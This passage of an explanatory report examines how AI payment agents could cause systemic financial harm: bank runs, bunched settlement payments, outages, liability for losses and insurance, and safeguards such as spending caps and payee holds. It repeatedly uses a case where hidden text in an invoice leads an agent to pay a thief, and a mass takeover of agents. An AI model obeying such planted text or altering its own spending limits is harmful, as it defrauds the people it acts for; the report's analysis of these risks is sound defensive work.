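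Many traders doubt that they will soon work beside such agents, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in believing that they are hard to replace, but their view is consistent with the Bank of England's survey, which found few British financial firms using agents to start payments or execute trades.

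### How far purchases resemble trades

Most purchases don't move prices in the way that drives a flash crash. If an agent buys a book for £18, the next customer usually pays £18 too, and nobody who owns a copy rushes to sell it. A bakery buys flour to bake with, so it has no reason to dump its sacks when flour gets cheaper. A mill with 400 sacks also can't sell 4,000, and a two-day delivery time gives someone a chance to notice a mistaken order and cancel it.

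Feedback can still arise through shortages. Suppose a mistaken order for 100 sacks lowers the stock that a mill shows online, and other bakeries' agents order 90 more to avoid running out. If each later round is also 90% of the one before, k is 0.9 and orders would total 1,000 sacks. With only 400 in stock, the mill runs out and the remaining orders move to its competitors. The posted price hasn't changed, but bakeries that ordered normally may have no flour. Delivery times make this worse, because a mill may need days to refill its warehouse, whereas a price can recover in minutes. Markets where prices rise quickly with demand, such as those for airline seats and hotel rooms, are somewhat closer to trading.

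False information about payments could also spread from firm to firm. In the invented economy of 10,000 firms, 30 agents fail in an ordinary month. Suppose each deceived agent passed the false bank details to its firm's trading partners, and this led 0.9 further firms on average to pay the thief. The number of victims would then grow from 30 to 300. If each firm confirmed new details by phone before passing them on, that average would fall close to zero. In the month when a shared flaw hits 6,000 firms, by contrast, the failures don't cause one another.

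Speed matters for purchases even without feedback. Suppose a fault makes the bakery's agent pay the same £840 flour bill once a second. If nobody notices for 45 minutes, it will send 2,700 payments totalling nearly £2.3 million, unless the account runs out first. A mandate with a weekly budget of £1,000 would stop the agent after one payment, if the payment software keeps a running total. Knight's failure is therefore a closer comparison for purchasing agents than the 2010 crash, even though it moved the market much less.

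The comparison with trading is most misleading when it comes to recovery. In the 23 minutes after the 2010 pause, investors who were adding to their holdings bought over 110,000 more contracts than they sold. Many probably thought the price was too low and expected to profit when it rose, so their self-interest helped reverse the fall. Exchanges can also cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices, and CME Group asked for uniform rules on when to do so.

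Some traders who deal at the bottom of a crash lose money even if the price recovers. BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound* reports that the retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million in the 2016 crash, about 5% of its net profit, although the pound soon regained most of its value. Knight did not recover its $460 million either.

Whether a payer can recover money depends partly on who received it. A flour mill that is paid 2,700 times for one delivery will normally return the extra, since it wants to keep the customer and has no right to the money. A thief who has put his own account on the bill has no reason to return anything, and once the payment is final, the bakery may have no way to recover it.

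## How faulty payments could spread through banks and settlement

When the bakery pays a thief £840, the money moves from the bakery's bank to the thief's. The bakery is poorer and its bank may have to refund it, but banks as a group hold as much money as before. Refunds would have to be very large to bring down a bank. A bank with £50 billion of deposits might keep £10 billion in cash or in bonds it can sell quickly. Refunding £840 to each of the 6,000 firms in the invented economy's bad month would use 0.05% of that £10 billion. At £100,000 each, the refunds would total £600 million, which would hurt profits badly but probably not close the bank.

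A bank can close much sooner if it runs out of cash. It may own good loans worth more than all its debts and still be unable to make this afternoon's payments. Small losses could therefore make the system fail only if they changed how other money moved. Agents could do this by moving deposits out of a bank at the same time, sending payments in bunches, or stopping work when a provider they share goes down.

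### How banks pay one another

If the bakery and its flour mill use different banks, the bakery's bank owes the mill's bank £840 after the payment. Banks settle these debts by moving money between accounts they hold at the central bank. The main systems for large payments, CHAPS in Britain and Fedwire in the United States, settle each payment individually and immediately. Britain's instant Faster Payments scheme totals what each bank owes and is owed, then settles the difference three times each working day.

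A large bank sends out far more in a day than it keeps in its central bank account, so it relies on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B £30 million, B owes C £30 million and C owes A £30 million. Each starts with £10 million. If A sends its £10 million to B, B can pass it to C, and C can pass it back to A. After three rounds, the same £10 million has settled all £90 million of debts.

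Now suppose a fault lets B receive payments but not send them.

| Step | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | £10m | £10m | £10m |
| A pays B | £0 | £20m | £10m |
| C pays A | £10m | £20m | £0 |
| A pays B again | £0 | £30m | £0 |

The banks have settled only £30 million, and A and C can't send anything more because B holds all the money. Nobody has stolen or lost any of it. A and C can keep paying by borrowing from the central bank until B recovers. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both lend to banks during the day against good collateral, so a blockage like this rarely spreads far.

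### Deposits that leave together

Most people leave their savings where they are even when another bank pays more. Davidovic and Tourpe note that this gives banks an "inertia dividend", which would disappear if agents continuously moved money to the best-paying accounts. That would mostly threaten banks' profits. The invented bank could keep its deposits by matching a competitor's rate, but paying one percentage point more on £50 billion would cost it £500 million a year.

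A rumour is more dangerous, because a higher interest rate won't reassure someone who thinks the bank is about to close. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve, customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and had asked for roughly another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, Washington Mutual, another American bank, lost $17 billion over about ten days.

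Customers withdrew their deposits from Silicon Valley Bank using phones and laptops, so a bank run can be very fast without AI agents. But many of those customers were start-ups that shared the same investors, and some of those investors told them to withdraw. Agents that watched the same share price or news feed could withdraw at the same time without anyone telling them to.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech on 16 November 2026 that even legitimate agents could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). He thought a run could shrink to minutes, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, 2026). The economist Simon Johnson told a congressional hearing that it would be "seconds, not minutes" before deposits left (Citizen Portal, *Lawmakers and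 experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*).

Existing rules are designed for slower bank runs. International standards require large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and they assume that as little as 5% of well-insured household deposits would leave in that time. A bank that meets this standard may still struggle if customers make a month's withdrawals in one morning, because it needs time to sell bonds or arrange a loan.

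How much agents could withdraw depends on the share of deposits they control and the share of agents that react. The invented bank has enough ready cash to cover 20% of its deposits. If agents controlled 5% of deposits and withdrew all of it, the bank would still have three quarters of its cash. If they controlled 20%, they could use up the cash, but only if all of them withdrew. If they controlled 40%, half of them would be enough. These thresholds would be lower if people heard about the withdrawals and joined in, and higher if the central bank lent the bank money. The share that agents control at a single bank matters more than the national average, because a bank popular with users of one agent could be at risk even if delegation is rare elsewhere.

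The danger comes from agents that manage cash, which would need much wider authority from their principals than a purchasing mandate gives. An agent that may spend £1,000 a week on flour, for example, can't move the bakery's savings.

Such agents might make runs less likely. Deposit insurance covers £120,000 per person or firm at each bank in Britain and $250,000 in the United States, and more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the American limit. An agent could spread a firm's money across several banks in advance to keep more of it insured, so a rumour about one bank would give the firm little reason to withdraw it. Human treasurers can do this too, but many don't.

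For now, agents also have trouble getting into bank accounts. Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorization that the banks could verify, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted automated access by outsiders. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, concludes that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will drain deposits from banks any time soon. Inertia may matter less as customers start using agents, because a customer has to overcome it only once, when she gives the agent permission.

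### Payments that arrive in a bunch

Agents could also strain banks without taking deposits away for long. Suppose a bank's customers send 5,000 payments of £10,000 each during a day and receive the same number. If the payments come in random order, most offset one another as the day goes on. The bank's largest shortfall during the day averages about 0.63√n payments, where n is the total number sent and received. Here n is 10,000, so the average is about 63 payments, or £0.63 million, compared with the £50 million the bank sends in total.

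Now suppose agents send some of the outgoing payments the moment the bank opens, while everything else still comes in random order.

| Share of outgoing payments sent at opening | Average cash the bank needs to get through the day |
|---|---|
| None | £0.63 million |
| 1% | £0.94 million |
| 10% | £5.1 million |
| 50% | £25 million |
| All | £50 million |

If 10% of payments are bunched together, the bank needs about eight times as much cash, even though its customers pay and receive the same amounts by evening. But the bank starts from a very low minimum, and real banks hold far more. They also cope with predictable bunches on paydays and tax deadlines. Agents would cause more trouble if they bunched payments at times nobody had predicted, for instance after an update changed how thousands of them decide when to pay.

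Bunching can also be harmless. If all banks' customers paid at the same minute, each bank would receive payments as it sent them. A system that settles only the difference would need little cash, and CHAPS has a feature that matches payments in opposite directions so that they can settle together. Bunching causes strain when most of the payers are at one bank and most of the payees are at another.

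AI agents may turn out to be good at managing banks' payments. Davidovic and Tourpe cite research by the Bank for International Settlements in which generative AI, without specialized training, kept precautionary reserves, sent urgent payments first and weighed the cost of cash against the cost of delay. The Bundesbank expects banks and other institutions to use agents to plan, bundle and submit payments. An agent that does this well for one bank may still cause trouble when many banks use similar agents. If every bank's agent saves cash by waiting for incoming payments before sending its own, they will all wait for one another.

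Shopping agents could become very common without much effect on settlement. CHAPS, Britain's high-value payment system, carries about nine tenths of the value of British payments but less than 1% of their number. A few large companies and banks that let agents time their payments would therefore affect settlement more than millions of people using agents to shop.

A fault in ordinary purchasing agents could still cause a dangerous surge of payments on an instant payment scheme. Suppose 6,000 bakeries use the same bank and keep £20,000 each in their accounts, and each bakery's agent starts paying the same £840 flour bill again every second. Together they would send about £5 million a second and run out of money in 24 seconds, after sending roughly £120 million.

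Banks in Faster Payments set cash aside to cover what they may owe at the next settlement, and the scheme stops accepting a bank's payments once the bank owes that amount. If this bank had set aside £100 million, it would reach the limit in about 20 seconds. The limit protects the other banks, but it applies to every payment, whether a duplicate flour payment or a deposit on a house, so payments from customers who have never used an agent would fail too. A weekly budget of £1,000 for each agent would prevent this, as it would for a single bakery.

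### What happened when banks could not send

On 21 November 1985, the Bank of New York, which handled trades in US government bonds for many dealers, had a fault much like Bank B's. When a bond arrived electronically, the Federal Reserve automatically took the payment from the bank's account. The bank normally then passed the bond on to the buyer and collected the money. A software fault stopped the bank from sending bonds on, but they kept arriving, so its money kept flowing out to other banks.

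By the end of the day the bank had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It fixed the fault and repaid the loan the next day, paying about $5 million in interest. The Fed could lend that much because the bank had good collateral and was clearly solvent. A central bank might hesitate longer if agents had sent thousands of wrong payments and nobody yet knew how much of the money the bank would recover.

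In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of real Fedwire payments to simulate a cyberattack on one of the five most active banks. The attack stopped the bank from sending payments for a day, while other banks kept paying it as usual. On average, this impaired 38% of the network.

The researchers counted a bank as impaired if it ended the day with far less in its central bank account than usual. They weighted banks by size and left out the one under attack, so a few big banks can account for much of the 38%. Many of the impaired banks could have borrowed what they lacked. The figure is therefore more a measure of how much emergency lending the system might need than a forecast of bank failures.

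The disruption in the simulation grew much worse when banks reacted to the uncertainty by holding on to their cash. Unsent payments were then worth more than 2.5 times the daily output of the American economy. The study also found that trouble starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the system, and that technology providers add to the risk by connecting banks that otherwise have little to do with one another.

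A real attack on such a provider caused far less damage. In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, Kotidis and Schreft (2022) used confidential daily data to trace an attack that lasted several days. Banks that relied on the provider sent fewer payments over Fedwire, even though the Fed gave them extra time. Other banks received less than they expected and ran short, but they borrowed or drew on their reserves to keep paying, so the disruption went no further.

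The case is encouraging, although it is only one attack. The disruption stopped at the second group of banks because they had cash or could borrow it. Agents would not directly change banks' access to cash, but they would make such an event more serious if they moved deposits out of the banks that were short. Those banks would then have to replace the missing payments and the withdrawn deposits at the same time.

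### When the agents stop and the clerks have gone

The same thing could happen to firms that share an agent provider. The provider might have an outage, or shut the service down as a precaution while it looked for a flaw. The effect on each firm depends on whether anyone there can still do the agent's work. A firm that has just bought an agent probably has a clerk who remembers how to pay the bills. Five years later the clerk may have left, and the remaining staff may not know which suppliers need paying first or who at the bank can approve an urgent transfer.

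Let d be the share of an economy's business payments that depend on the provider, and c the share of those that firms can still make by hand. After an outage of T days, firms have delayed d(1 − c)T days' worth of payments. If d is 40%, c is 20% and the outage lasts three days, the backlog is 0.4 × 0.8 × 3, or nearly one day's payments for the whole economy. If firms had kept enough staff to make 90% of the affected payments by hand, the backlog would be about an eighth as large.

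A bank holiday also delays a day of payments without causing a crisis, but firms know the date in advance and can pay wages early. An outage comes without warning. Some payments can wait much longer than others. A mill that allows customers 30 days to pay may not notice a three-day delay, but a baker who lives from payday to payday will notice a missed wage on the first evening. Firms could therefore get through a short outage with a small staff if the staff knew which payments were urgent.

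In a longer outage, the shortage could pass from firm to firm as it passed between Banks A, B and C. The bakeries still have their money, but the mill can't pay its farmers until the bakeries pay it. Banks could lend to the mill, since the unpaid money is still in other customers' accounts. But they would need to process many urgent loan applications at once, possibly with agents from the provider that had just gone down. Once service resumed, the agents might send almost a day's backlog of payments within minutes, and payments bunched like that strain settlement.

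An agent outage at one large bank could do damage even if no other firm in the country had delegated anything to agents. This could happen if the bank used agents to release its large payments and had no other way to release them. In the simulation by Eisenbach and colleagues, the trouble also began with a single bank. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a London banking conference that an outage could interrupt settlement and leave firms unable to hand over collateral or meet demands for cash from trading partners. She said worried customers might then withdraw their money, leaving the firms weaker if anything else went wrong.

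### What central banks make of the risk

In a November 2026 report, the Bank of England attributed growing cyber and operational risks partly to more sophisticated agents and to models that anyone can download and run. It added that shared dependencies can make disruption worse. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority and independence, according to Business Quarter. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden had said in June that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything agents do.

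In their risk table for the IMF, Davidovic and Tourpe attribute shortages of cash during the day both to agents that optimize the timing of payments and to payment companies that fail to limit them. They list central banks among those who would bear the cost, because central banks would have to lend. The Bundesbank warns that herd behaviour by similar agents could amplify systemic risk. It also sees the technology concentrating on a few protocols and platforms, with European payments depending on foreign suppliers. According to EconoTimes, Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, is similarly worried about financial firms that use a small group of vendors for critical services.

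These are judgements about what might happen. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but this is little evidence of a risk from agents. The worries Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to finance AI, and a fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings disappoint, all of which could happen without an agent sending a payment.

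Agents still have only a limited role in systemically important functions, and central banks report considerable strength in the financial system. In July, the Bank of England judged that British banks had enough capital and "high levels of liquidity", and in November it found that the financial system had stayed resilient through a volatile few months. The July evidence included tests of whether banks could survive a severe rise in energy prices and the recession that would follow. A recession drains a bank over months or years, so passing that test is weaker evidence that it could survive a large share of its depositors' agents withdrawing money on the same morning.

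## Who bears the loss when an agent is deceived

When hidden text in an invoice leads the bakery's agent to pay a thief £840, the loss could fall on the bakery, one of the two banks or the company that supplied the agent. Who bears the loss affects security as well as fairness, because a firm that can prevent fraud but doesn't bear the losses from it will usually spend too little on prevention.

### A safeguard that nobody buys

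Suppose a company supplies purchasing agents to 10,000 small firms, which together lose £500,000 a year to altered invoices. The company could spend £200,000 a year phoning suppliers to confirm every change of bank details, which would prevent £400,000 of those losses. The company and its customers would together be £200,000 a year better off.

If customers bear all the losses, the company spends £200,000 on the calls and saves nothing. If it refunds a tenth of the losses, the calls save it only £40,000. It saves more than it spends only if it bears more than half of the losses.

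The customers could pay for the calls themselves, which would cost each of them £20 a year and save them £40 on average. But a bakery can't easily tell whether its provider makes the calls, and a competing provider that skips them can charge £20 less.

Ross Anderson, who investigated cash-machine fraud in the 1990s, saw the same problem in how banks treated customers who denied making a withdrawal. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was at fault. British banks could insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer to prove otherwise, as the woman in Hastings found. Anderson later wrote that American banks spent less on security than British banks but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. But the two countries' banks differed in other ways, and the British banks' fraud figures were unreliable.

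Refunds can also make customers careless, since a bakery sure of a refund has less reason to check an invoice. Anderson's evidence suggests that abuse was a small problem with cash machines, where false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year. Carelessness could cost more with agents, because customers choose which agent to use and how much authority to give it.

### The altered invoice under British rules

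British and American rules already give many fraud victims a refund, but regulators wrote them for payments that people make.

| Rule | Who can claim | What they get back if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| UK Payment Services Regulations 2017 (unauthorized payments) | People and firms | Normally everything, from their own bank |
| UK reimbursement rule, October 2024 (authorized push payment fraud) | Consumers, charities and very small firms | Up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 |
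| US Regulation E (unauthorized electronic transfers) | People with personal accounts | All but $50 if they report the loss within two days, or all but $500 within 60 days |

Under the 2017 regulations, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. RUSI points out that a customer can consent in advance, without approving each payment. The bakery's bank would therefore argue that the owner consented when she told her agent to settle invoices. She would reply that she had agreed to pay her flour supplier, not an account named in a hidden sentence. The rules don't make clear which of them is right.

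The answer may depend on what she told the agent. If she limited it to accounts she had already verified, she has a good argument that this payment went beyond her consent. If she let it choose whom to pay, the bank's case is stronger. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from an American banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. A signed mandate would help, if the bank can get it.

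If the payment counts as authorized, the owner can try to claim under the October 2024 rule, which covers a firm as small as hers. She would get back at least £740 of her £840. But the rule applies when a fraudster sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software. RUSI says the rules don't clarify whether deceiving software counts.

The owner can reasonably argue that the bank should refund her. The fraudster wrote to her business to take its money, and she would have refused to pay if she had known the truth. Contract law usually holds a firm to what its software agrees to, so it would be odd if a bank could refuse a refund because only the software was deceived. The bank could answer that the refund rule was written for payments made by people. The rule requires the bank to warn customers and lets it refuse refunds to those who are grossly careless,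 and neither condition makes much sense for a customer who never saw the payment.

The bakery could lose both arguments. If the bank shows that the owner authorized the payment and that nobody deceived her, she would bear the whole £840.

If the customer's claim succeeds under the October 2024 rule, her bank and the thief's bank each pay half. That gives the thief's bank a reason to check more carefully who opens accounts with it. The agent's provider pays nothing unless someone sues it, although it may be the firm best placed to make the agent resist hidden text.

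### European and American rules

The European Parliament and EU governments reached a deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it doesn't apply yet. Britain's 2017 regulations are based on the EU directive that the new regulation will replace, so for now a bakery in Lyon would have much the same argument with its bank about consent as one in Britain.

The new regulation, which wasn't written with agents in mind, will require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. This would not help the bakery, because the thief posed as a flour supplier. According to the Parliament's summary of the deal, payments that a fraudster starts or alters will also count as unauthorized. The owner could argue that the hidden text altered her payment, but the bank could answer that nobody changed the order after her agent sent it. A bank without adequate fraud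 prevention will be liable for customers' losses. An online platform may have to repay banks if it knew about fraudulent content and left it up, so some losses could fall on companies outside banking that could have stopped the fraud.

In the United States, Regulation E would not cover the bakery, because it protects only personal accounts. A business depends mainly on state commercial law and its contract with the bank, which give it a weak claim if its own agent sent the payment order through the agreed security checks.

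Suppose instead that a homeowner's agent pays a plumber's altered bill from her personal account. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for American retail banks, explains that the bank normally must prove that a transfer was authorized. But the limits on her loss may not apply if she gave someone else her card or login and that person went beyond her instructions. The limits apply again once she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. They also apply if someone obtained the login by fraud or robbery, but here the thief never had the login and only misled the agent she had given it to.

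The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. No regulator or court has yet decided, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. If an agent does count, the homeowner probably pays. Credit cards raise a similar question, because liability under American law depends on whether whoever used the card had the holder's "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

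It matters less in the United States than in Britain whether deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer. Under Regulation E, an American who is tricked into sending a transfer herself generally has no right to a refund, so proving that the thief deceived her would not help much.

### What American banks put in their contracts

In the autumn of 2026, several American banks set their own rules on who bears the loss. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, a notice to customers, says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, which treats an agent's instructions as authorized "without further verification". Wells Fargo also disclaims any duty to review what agents do, even if someone has manipulated the information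 they act on.

A Wells Fargo customer who cancels an agent's access remains responsible until she notifies the bank, and she has to keep proof of the cancellation and show it on request. A spokesperson defended this by saying customers can give and cancel permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Colliander also quotes a consultant, Elaine Duffus, who asks what happens if a customer does everything right and the agent carries on anyway.

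JPMorgan's new terms make customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts responsible for all losses. Citi's terms do the same, even if the AI tool leaks the customer's login or is hacked. These contracts can't remove rights under Regulation E, and both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms acknowledge legal limits. The contracts matter most where the law is unclear, or for business accounts that Regulation E doesn't protect.

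The terms are reasonable in some respects. A bank doesn't choose its customer's agent and can't test it. If it had to refund every mistake by any agent, it would probably stop all agents from making payments, as many banks already do. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that large American banks would let outside agents view accounts but not make payments on their own. But the customer can't test the agent either, and a bank that never pays for agents' mistakes has less reason to watch for strange payments.

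Banks also profit from keeping rivals out. Colliander notes that Citi's terms exempt its own agents, and that outside agents threaten banks' cheap deposits. In the financial technology newsletter *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) says that some of the banks blocking agents are helping Meta design an approved way for agents to get access. Beliūnas adds that the most alarming claims about agents exceeding customers' instructions remain unverified.

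Lawyers expect the disputes to reach court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Regulators may act sooner, as they are reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

### Who wants whom to pay

RUSI reports that in October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers about "rogue agents" and the risks of a "liability transfer". The warning is sound, but JPMorgan's terms do transfer the liability.

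Six banks were more welcoming towards shopping agents in September: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) describes their joint principles for these agents. The banks want sellers and payment firms to know when an agent is involved. They also want more openness about how agents decide, better protection of customers' data, and freedom for shoppers and merchants to choose between services that work together. They warned that agents might steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

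These proposals would make disputes easier to investigate, but none of the ones Reuters lists would settle who pays. They would also help banks commercially by making it harder for a technology company to keep shoppers inside its own payment system. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already pressing ahead when the banks published the proposals.

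Card networks promise cardholders that they won't have to pay for unauthorized transactions, which goes beyond what American law requires. This promise helped persuade people to use cards, and merchant fees help cover its cost. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard now sell products for managing the risks of agents and are working on a shared way to identify agents. Both companies have a strong interest in keeping agents on cards. An agent that looks for the cheapest way to pay might choose a stablecoin instead, which would save the merchant a fee but leave the buyer without the card's protection.

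Merchants want low fees and reliable proof that a customer will stand by her agent's order. When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the merchant may have to return the money even after shipping the goods. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that merchants could also become responsible for fraud by agents if their contracts require them to check transactions.

Agent providers can limit their exposure through their terms of service. Many online services require customers to settle disputes by private arbitration and bar them from suing as a group. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium therefore doubted that many people would pursue small claims. People who build their own agents may have no provider to sue. Revised EU rules that take effect in December 2026 treat software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. They cover injury, damaged property and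 lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a wrong payment.

Consumer groups want banks to bear more of the loss. Well before agents could shop, the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, argued that the law should protect people who are tricked into sending money. Such groups represent the people who would receive the refunds, so they may give less weight to higher fees for everyone else.

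The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new laws are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry write private rules, as card networks did, to bind agent developers as well as banks and merchants. Such rules could come quickly and cover companies that banking regulators don't supervise, but the companies that wrote them would be deciding how much they themselves should pay.

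PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's FCA plans a public framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and how they carry out transactions. Clear rules on authority could settle whether the bakery's owner consented to the £840 payment. Rules on accountability might make a provider responsible when its agent follows a stranger's instructions, but identifying the responsible firm doesn't in itself require that firm to pay.

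### Costs that a refund doesn't cover

Even if every victim got a full refund, the firms that can prevent a shared failure might still spend too little on preventing it. In the invented economy of 10,000 firms, someone exploits a shared flaw about once in 42 years, and 6,000 firms lose money in one month. Refunding them £840 each would cost about £5 million, but wouldn't cover the losses to everyone else. Suppose those losses come to £20 million, because banks stop payments to investigate, suppliers can't pay wages on time and thousands of disputes delay other customers' claims.

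Such a month has a 2.4% chance of happening in any given year. A provider that refunds all its customers would expect to pay about £121,000 a year for these attacks, while outsiders would expect to lose £480,000. A safeguard that prevented the attacks for £300,000 a year would be worth buying for the economy as a whole, but the provider would lose £179,000 a year by buying it.

Outsiders who have no contract with the agent's provider would find it hard to make the provider pay. British and American courts rarely let people in that position recover purely financial losses, such as those caused by wages arriving three days late because a stranger's agent failed.

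The provider may also be too small to pay. If 6,000 firms each lost £100,000, a provider with £50 million of assets could refund only a twelfth of the £600 million total before going bankrupt, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. If banks had to make the refunds instead, customers would be more likely to get their money back, but the banks would be paying for a flaw they didn't create and might not be able to fix.

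Customers contribute to the problem too. A bakery that picks the most popular agent makes that agent a slightly more valuable target but pays nothing for the added risk to other users. A guaranteed refund removes one of the bakery's few reasons to choose a less common product. Banking regulators address a similar problem by requiring the largest international banks to hold extra capital, because their failure would hurt so many others. Regulators could similarly charge dominant agent providers, but they would first have to estimate the harm, and no loss records exist to base an estimate on.

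### Insuring against a shared flaw

Insurance could protect the bakery whatever the courts decide, and an insurer could require precautions such as phoning suppliers about new bank details. In the invented economy, losses from deceived clerks would be easy to insure because the monthly total hardly varies. About 200 firms a month lose £840 each, so claims come to £168,000 a month, or £16.80 for each insured firm.

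With agents, average claims fall to about £35,000 a month, or £3.50 a firm. But the insurer also needs £5 million ready for the month when a shared flaw hits. If investors want 8% a year for keeping that money available, each firm's premium rises by about £3.40 a month. This nearly doubles the price of cover to £6.90, which is still less than half the price of cover for the clerks.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how often the bad month will come. If it came once in four years instead of once in 42 years, claims would average about £12.50 a firm, and an insurer charging £6.90 would lose money in the long run. The insurer might not notice the problem from past claims in time, because there would be about a 60% chance of no bad month in the first two years. Claims would then average only £2.50 a firm over that period, and competition might push premiums down towards that figure.

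Insurers handle some correlated risks by spreading them around the world, because a flood in Yorkshire and an earthquake in Chile rarely lead to claims in the same week. This works less well for losses from deceived agents, because firms in both places may use the same model.

Insurers usually limit or exclude such risks. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude some catastrophic losses from government-backed attacks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

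An insurer that offers cover could charge more to firms whose agents run on a model that many of its other customers already use. A bakery using that model would then pay for some of the risk it adds by sharing the model's weaknesses with other firms. But the premium would reflect only the claims that insurer expects to pay. It would leave out losses to people without a policy, such as workers whose wages arrive late.

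## Which safeguards limit damage to the whole system

Insurance can repay stolen money, but preventing thousands of payments from going wrong on the same morning takes other safeguards. Some of these reduce a firm's average loss much more than they reduce the losses an economy might face in its worst month.

Suppose better training halves the agents' ordinary failures in the invented economy of 10,000 firms, from 30 firms a month to 15. The average number of firms affected falls from 42 a month to 27, but a shared flaw still hits 6,000 firms in the bad month. A spending cap, by contrast, doesn't stop a forged bill for £40, but it can keep those 6,000 losses small.

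### Rules the agent can't change

Some of the most dependable limits are spending caps and lists of approved payees that ordinary code enforces outside the language model. Hidden text may lead the agent to try to spend more, but it doesn't affect the software that totals the day's spending. In tests on AP2, such checks blocked altered baskets without blocking any legitimate purchases.

Limits on an agent's mandate only work if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues point out that AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty, so a mandate without limits passes the same check as a strict one. Payment firms could refuse any agent's mandate that lacks a cap, but they would turn away some customers.

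If one payment company enforces spending caps for thousands of firms, a bug in its code could remove all the caps at once. An agent should also have no power to change its own cap, because an attacker who took control of the agent could use that power to raise the cap.

### What a cap and a delay do to a mass attack

Suppose an attacker takes over 100,000 agents, and each sends one £50 payment a minute to an account the attacker controls. If the payment companies take 30 minutes to notice and stop the payments, the agents can send 100,000 × £50 × 30, or £150 million.

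Now give each agent a daily cap of £200. Each can make only four payments, so the total is £20 million. With N agents, a cap of C, payments of p a minute and T minutes before anyone stops them, the most they can send in a day is:

N × min(C, p × T)

The cap makes no difference if someone stops the attack within four minutes. After that, it fixes the day's loss however slowly people react.

Under a 24-hour hold, the agent can order a payment to a new payee, but the money doesn't leave until a day later. If someone discovers the fraud within that day and cancels the waiting payments, the attacker gets nothing.

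| Safeguard | Fraud stopped after 2 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10m | £150m | £7.5bn, if the accounts hold that much |
| £200 daily cap | £10m | £20m | £40m |
| 24-hour hold on new payees | £0 | £0 | £300m |
| Both | £0 | £0 | £20m |

A hold only delays losses unless someone checks the waiting payments before it expires. The last column shows that after 25 hours, the payments from the first hour have gone through and another £5 million leaves every minute. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank sent their orders over a weekend, when a 24-hour hold might have expired before staff returned.

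The table also assumes that every stolen payment goes to a new payee. If the attacker controlled a shop that 10,000 of the agents had already paid, those agents could send it £15 million in half an hour despite the hold, or £2 million if the cap also applied. A patient thief could also get an account approved in advance, which is a reason to hold unusually large payments to familiar payees too.

### What caps and holds cost

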